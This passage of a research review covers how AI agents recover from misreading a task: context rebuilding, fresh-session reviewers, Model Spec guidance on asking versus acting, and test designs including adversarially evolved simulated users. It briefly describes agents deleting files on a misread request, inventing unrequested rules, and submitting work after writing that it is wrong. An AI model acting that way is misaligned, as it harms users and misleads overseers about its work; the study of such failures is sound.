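Whether to delete, ask or restart depends on how hard it is to recover lost information. In a controlled game with 200 bird species, always deleting the suspect constraint took an average of 217 turns, while always asking about it took 22. Restarting took 428, partly because new misunderstandings kept arising at the same rate. But with hotel and restaurant requests, where a single question could recover each lost detail, restarting took 3.2 turns, compared with 2.6 for Loci.

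Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's misunderstandings. Recovery took far longer when Llama picked the suspect constraints, and Loci's picks reduced the number of turns by 41%. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreading may also have distorted Llama's choice of suspects. But Loci also had a list of every possible answer and a formula for weighing them, which might explain the difference. Asking a different model to pick the suspects would show more clearly whether the problem was that Llama was diagnosing its own misreading.

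Loci needs a finite list of things the user might want, and the right one has to be on it. Such a list exists for flights but not for the possible framings of an open-ended task. Loci also assumes that the user doesn't change their mind. It starts from an explicit rejection, and an agent that puts a block in the wrong bowl may never receive one.

### Rebuilding the task from the user's messages

AC3, the system in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, discards much more. A separate model writes a description of the task from the user's messages alone. It then compares the assistant's work with this description and lists what fits and what doesn't. If it finds a serious problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description, a short summary of the work that fits, and the user's latest message. The first step works like the mediator that Liu, Zhu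 and colleagues tested, but AC3 also reviews the assistant's earlier work.

Rebuilding the context this way raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database tasks that a simulated user revealed bit by bit, and from 83.0% to 92.0% on 100 programming tasks. On the database tasks, just leaving out the assistant's replies, with no analysis, gave 69.2%. In a larger test on conversations selected because models often failed them, the rebuild turned 350 wrong final answers into right ones and 93 right answers into wrong ones, so about one change in five was for the worse.

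On maths problems, the gain may have little to do with the history. The analysis already contained the answer in 47% of cases, and accuracy didn't improve in the rest. On database and programming tasks, the analysis rarely contained the answer, and the gains remained when those cases were excluded.

An ordinary summary didn't have the same effect. When a model faithfully condensed the database conversations at each turn, accuracy was 53.3%, and using twice as many calls for the summaries gave 47.7%. None of the 340 summaries the researchers examined pointed out an error by the assistant, so any misreading carried over into the new context. The neutral summary in Shnaidman's experiment worked much better, but its author knew what to leave out. It omitted the user's insistence on the wrong answer and stated that no claim by the user counted as verified. A harness that compacts a long run to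 save space has no information about which statements are unreliable.

AC3 removes helpful passages along with harmful ones. When the researchers tested it on 66 passages from the deletion test described earlier, the rebuild kept only 5. It removed every passage that had been doing harm and every one that had been helping. AC3 therefore works best when the user's messages contain everything the task needs.

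Tasks with tools often don't meet that condition. On the simulated support calls described earlier, three models completed 58%, 58% and 72% of tasks with a cautious version of AC3 that also tracked the tool results, and 68%, 70% and 79% with the full history. These differences could be due to chance, but no version of AC3 did better than the full history.

AC3 also needs two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyses, which added about 20% to the cost of the support calls in a test with GPT-5-mini. Its benefit for replies in real conversations depends on which model judges them. GPT-5-mini preferred the replies written with AC3, but in one check three other models preferred those written after simply omitting the assistant's earlier messages.

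### A reviewer who starts afresh

A reviewer in a new session can work without any of the old conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions. The overall F1 score combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct.

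| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, sees only the product | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, sees the product and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The only clear difference is between the new session that saw just the product and the second review in the same session. The new session's lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance. The first version of the paper reported that lead as significant too, but Song later excluded one run of the same-session review because its records couldn't be verified.

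Even the clear difference has other possible explanations. The reviews in the same session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English, which could affect both the reviewing and the scoring. The second reviewer could also see the first review, so it may have left out errors that the first had already reported. A new session at least uses fewer tokens, about 5,000 compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. But every kind of reviewer missed more than 70% of the errors.

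A reviewer who sees only the result can't detect a wrong framing, because a red block in a red bowl looks correct to anyone who doesn't know the request. Song's reviewers did slightly worse when they had the original request, but few of the planted errors, such as wrong facts, contradictions and omissions, required knowing the request to detect. To catch a misreading, the reviewer needs both the result and the request in the user's own words, and is probably better off without the agent's interpretation of it. In some of the failed multi-agent runs described earlier, the checker had only another agent's garbled version of the request.

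## How to test whether an agent can drop a wrong framing

Before testing whether a new prompt, an edited history or a fresh reviewer helps an agent drop a wrong framing, a developer has to decide what the agent should do. Depending on the evidence, the agent should revise its framing, ask the user, or carry on and state its assumptions.

### When to revise, ask or carry on

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, treats misunderstanding a task as a separate risk from making mistakes while carrying it out. For example, an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. The Model Spec says that when the user's intent is unclear, the model should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should be especially careful about actions it can't undo. But it should also avoid trivial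 questions, since users who have to confirm every small step may start to approve everything automatically.

A simple rule captures this trade-off. Let q be the probability that the framing is wrong, L the cost of acting on it if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$q\,L > c$$

Suppose a question takes three minutes of the user's time (all figures here are invented). If the agent is about to send 500 emails and a misreading would take two hours to fix, it should ask even if the chance of a misreading is only 3%. If it is about to write a draft that would take four minutes to replace, asking is worthwhile only when that chance is above 75%, and in that case the agent should be working from the other reading anyway. Below 75%, it should write the draft and state its assumption.

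| What the agent knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The evidence clearly favours another framing | Revise, repair the earlier work and tell the user |
| Two framings are plausible and a mistake would be costly | Ask before acting |
| Two framings are plausible and a mistake would be cheap to undo | Carry on and state the assumption |
| The contrary evidence is weak, and the instruction still supports the framing on a second reading | Keep the framing |

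The Model Spec also gives authority to the user's instructions and none to the model's own earlier messages, so the word "mismatching" should outweigh anything the agent has since written about matching colours. If the agent suspects that the user mistyped, it should ask before doing anything consequential, rather than quietly follow the reading it prefers. Models should also act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless someone has told them otherwise. An agent that follows this rule will do less harm if it wrongly believes it is in a test.

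OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic gives its models fewer fixed rules. It explains in *Claude new constitution* that it wants models to "apply broad principles" because people can't anticipate every situation in which a rule might work badly. This leaves more work to the tester, who has to decide before each test which responses count as good judgment. OpenAI, in the Model Spec, and Anthropic, in *Claude's Constitution*, both warn that their models don't always behave as intended, so the documents give testers a standard but no evidence that a model would meet it.

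### Choosing the misreading and the evidence

Researchers can either wait for an agent to misread a task or plant a misreading in its history. Natural misreadings are more realistic, but each model misreads different tasks, so a strong model that misreads only the most confusing instructions could look worse at recovering than a weak model that misreads easy ones. Planting the same misreading gives every model the same problem, but it might be a mistake the agent would never have made. As a compromise, researchers can collect misreadings from the agent's earlier runs and plant them in new runs of the same tasks.

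Planting a framing also lets researchers vary its apparent author. Only the author's name should differ between conditions. Some of the short-question experiments changed other details too, which made the effect of authorship hard to isolate.

The contrary evidence should vary in strength. Showing the original instruction again can provide conclusive evidence. An error message with several ordinary causes may justify a second look but not a change of framing. If all the evidence in a test is conclusive, an agent that drops its framing at the first surprise will score as well as one that weighs the evidence.

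Researchers should vary the timing of the evidence separately from the amount of work the agent has built on its error. An agent can spend 40 steps reading files without changing anything, or write ten files in five steps. If the agent has always done more work by the time late evidence arrives, a low success rate could mean that it has become attached to its framing or just that it has more to repair. A test could compare an agent that has only made a plan, one that has written files and one that has sent a message it can't take back.

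### Users who let mistakes stand

Simulated users usually cooperate, so an agent may recover only because the user tells it what went wrong. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for users who make agents fail while leaving the task possible. Their method works as follows:

1. An agent works with a simulated user whose persona, a written description, sets how the user communicates.
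2. Another model reads the conversations and rewrites the persona to make the agent fail more often.
3. Automatic checks reject personas that break the task, for example by having the user invent facts.
4. After 15 rounds, the researchers choose the persona that lowered scores most on a separate set of tasks and test it on new ones.

In all 12 settings, GPT-5.4's average score was 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points lower with these users than with the ordinary simulated user. The researchers then repeated the search for each of seven agents on four kinds of task. The score fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 points, though in eight of them the fall was within the margin of error.

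Xie and colleagues identified ten user behaviours, including "uncorrected assumptions", in which the user lets a wrong inference or unfinished work stand. Others include giving little information and revealing requests one at a time. A persona can combine several behaviours, so the falls in score don't show how much the user's failure to correct the agent lowers the score by itself.

In one conversation, a user wants a Python function that describes the weather from a temperature and a wind speed. GPT-5.4 asks about the units, the cut-off points and the style of the phrases in a single message. The user says the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase will do. GPT-5.4 then makes up its own cut-offs without asking again, and submits a function that returns "freezing with a light breeze" where the user needed "cold and gentle". The user's persona included an instruction to answer repeated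 questions, so one more message would probably have revealed the rules.

A difficult simulated user can also ruin a test by making the task impossible. The researchers checked 872 conversations from an earlier test with difficult users and found that in 28% of them the simulated user had made an error that mattered to the task. For their own method, human reviewers examined 150 failed conversations that had passed the automatic checks, judged 148 of them valid and found a specific mistake by the agent in 143.

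The results also depend on which model plays the user. GPT-5.4 played the user during the search, and the persona found for telephone support lowered the agent's score by 25.3 points. When two other models played the same persona, the score fell by only 4.3 and 4.9 points. Anyone comparing agents should therefore use the same user model for all of them, then repeat the comparison with a different one.

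Testing with a user persona chosen because it causes failures shows how badly an agent can perform, but not how it performs with a typical user. To measure how much an agent relies on being corrected, researchers could compare its performance with two users who know the same facts and answer direct questions truthfully. One would point out the agent's wrong assumptions, and the other would do so only if the agent asked.

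### A worked example with 200 tasks

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose researchers have 200 tasks with instructions that are easy to misread. For each task, they write a plausible wrong framing and prepare a tool result that contradicts it. The agent attempts every task three times, in separate sessions:

| What the agent's context contains | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
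| Clean restart, with no earlier framing | 160 | 80% |
| A wrong framing attributed to a colleague | 110 | 55% |
| The same wrong framing attributed to the agent | 60 | 30% |

The agent loses 50 points between the clean restart and the last condition, and the middle condition splits this loss in two:

$$80 - 30 = (80 - 55) + (55 - 30) = 25 + 25$$

A wrong framing in the context lowers the score by 25 points when it is attributed to a colleague and by 50 when it is attributed to the agent. If these were real results, a harness that relabelled the agent's old framing as a colleague's could recover at most half of the loss, while removing the framing could recover all of it.

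The split is valid only if all three conditions have the same tool result, the same number of remaining steps and the same files. If the wrong framing comes with six badly written files and the clean restart begins with an empty folder, part of the 50 points comes from having to repair the files. Some of the first 25 points could also come from deference to a colleague or from a longer context. A version of the framing with no named author would test for deference, and unrelated text of the same length would test for the effect of length.

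With 200 tasks, each 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, if the conditions are treated as independent samples. With 20 tasks, the margin would be nearly 30 points, so either half of the loss could be due to chance.

The researchers also need a control in which the agent's framing is right and they give it a misleading hint. The hint should look like the genuine evidence in the other conditions, but the agent must be able to refute it by checking the instruction. In the block task, the agent could be on its way to the blue bowl when it finds a label in the scene that reads "red blocks, red bowl". If the agent abandons the right framing in 20 of the 200 tasks, its false-reversal rate is 10%. The researchers could measure how often it abandons a right framing anyway by running the tasks without a hint.

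Now suppose a developer tries a prompt that tells the agent to question its framing. Success with the agent's own wrong framing rises from 30% to 50%, but false reversals rise from 10% to 25%. As with the requests to reconsider described earlier, the net effect depends on how often the initial framing is right, but here it also depends on how often misleading hints occur in real work. Suppose 10 of every 100 real runs begin with a wrong framing, and every false reversal ruins a run. The prompt saves two of those 10 runs. If the other 90 all contain a misleading hint, it ruins 13.5 of them. If only nine of the 90 contain one, it ruins about 1.4, so the prompt helps slightly overall.

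### Measuring each part of recovery

The share of tasks solved doesn't show where recovery fails. An agent that never looks at the evidence and one that understands it but leaves the wrong files in place can get the same score. Separate measures can tell them apart:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of runs in which the agent mentions the contrary evidence or checks it, for example by rereading the instruction |
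| Abandoning | Share of runs in which the agent stops acting on the wrong framing and doesn't return to it |
| Time to recovery | Number of steps from the arrival of the evidence to the point where the agent starts acting on the right framing and keeps to it |
| Removal | Share of the work built on the wrong framing that the agent removes or repairs |
| False reversals | Share of runs with a right framing in which the agent abandons it |

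Some agents reread their instructions every few steps whatever happens, so they would seem to notice problems even when they hadn't. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often the same agent rereads after a harmless tool result. An agent may also notice a problem without writing it down, so the measured rate is a lower bound on how often it notices.

Researchers should judge whether an agent has dropped a framing by what it does. An agent can write that its idea is wrong and still submit it, as the run with the isopropyl ester showed. It can also replace one wrong framing with another, so researchers should separately count the runs in which it reaches the right one.

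The calculation of time to recovery has to include runs that never recover. Suppose four of nine runs recover after 2, 3, 5 and 6 steps, and the other five haven't recovered when the test stops at step 40. The median for the four successes is 4 steps, which makes the agent look quick, but the median for all nine runs is more than 40.

The test must also run long enough for the agent to recover after it sees evidence against its framing. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* measured how many actions players of unfamiliar games took to recognise a rule after it first came into play. People averaged 90.8 actions and agents averaged 24.4, so a test that stopped ten steps after the evidence arrived could miss many recoveries.

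Testers who measure how much bad work an agent removes should also measure how much good work it destroys. If six of an agent's ten files depend on a misreading, and it repairs three of those but deletes one of the four good files, it has removed 50% of the bad work and lost 25% of the good. If someone has already read a message, the closest the agent can come to removing it is to send a correction. OpenAI's Model Spec suggests that an agent planning something irreversible keep a clear record of its actions and explain how to reverse them or limit the damage. Testers could use such a record to check whether the agent has told the user about everything it did under the wrong framing.

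### How people compare

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* gives a rough idea of how people handle false beliefs. It uses ARC-AGI-3 games, in which players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The researchers recorded 64 paid participants thinking aloud as they played, and reminded them to keep talking after about ten seconds of silence. They counted a false conclusion only if the player had accepted it, not merely considered it, and a correction only if the player replaced that same belief.

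In 144 completed games, they found 15 accepted false conclusions about the rules, of which players later corrected 11. One player thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking on its white endpoint was enough. The table compares the participants with agents in 119 successful runs:

| Kind of error | Corrected by people | Corrected by agents |
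|---|---|---|
| False conclusion about a rule | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Plan that failed | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Slip in carrying out an action | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Both groups recovered from failed plans more often than they corrected false beliefs. This makes sense because a failed plan usually has a visible result, while a false belief about a rule may go unnoticed for a long time.

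The similar percentages in the first row don't show that people and agents are equally good at changing their minds. With only 15 cases, the true figure for people could plausibly be from about 48% to 89%. The analysis also leaves out unfinished games, so it misses any false belief that led someone to give up. The players in the analysis who never corrected a false belief, or never said aloud that they had, still won.

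Agents had about five recorded false conclusions per run, while people had about one in every ten games. Much of that gap could arise because agents write their beliefs down in notes and code, where researchers can check them, but people don't say everything they think.

Most of these errors concern a single rule rather than the whole task. The study's closest measure of framing is its count of occasions when a player didn't know a level's goal. People had at least one possible goal in mind on 36 of 57 such occasions, and agents on 79 of 83. Agents may be quicker to guess at a goal, or they may just be more likely to write their guesses down.

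A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same misleading instructions and contrary evidence, and count every attempt. People can't forget what they have just done, so the clean restart would need a different group of participants. It would also be hard to convince people that they had written something they hadn't. Researchers could instead compare people who misread the task themselves with others who take over at the same point, with the same notes and half-finished work.
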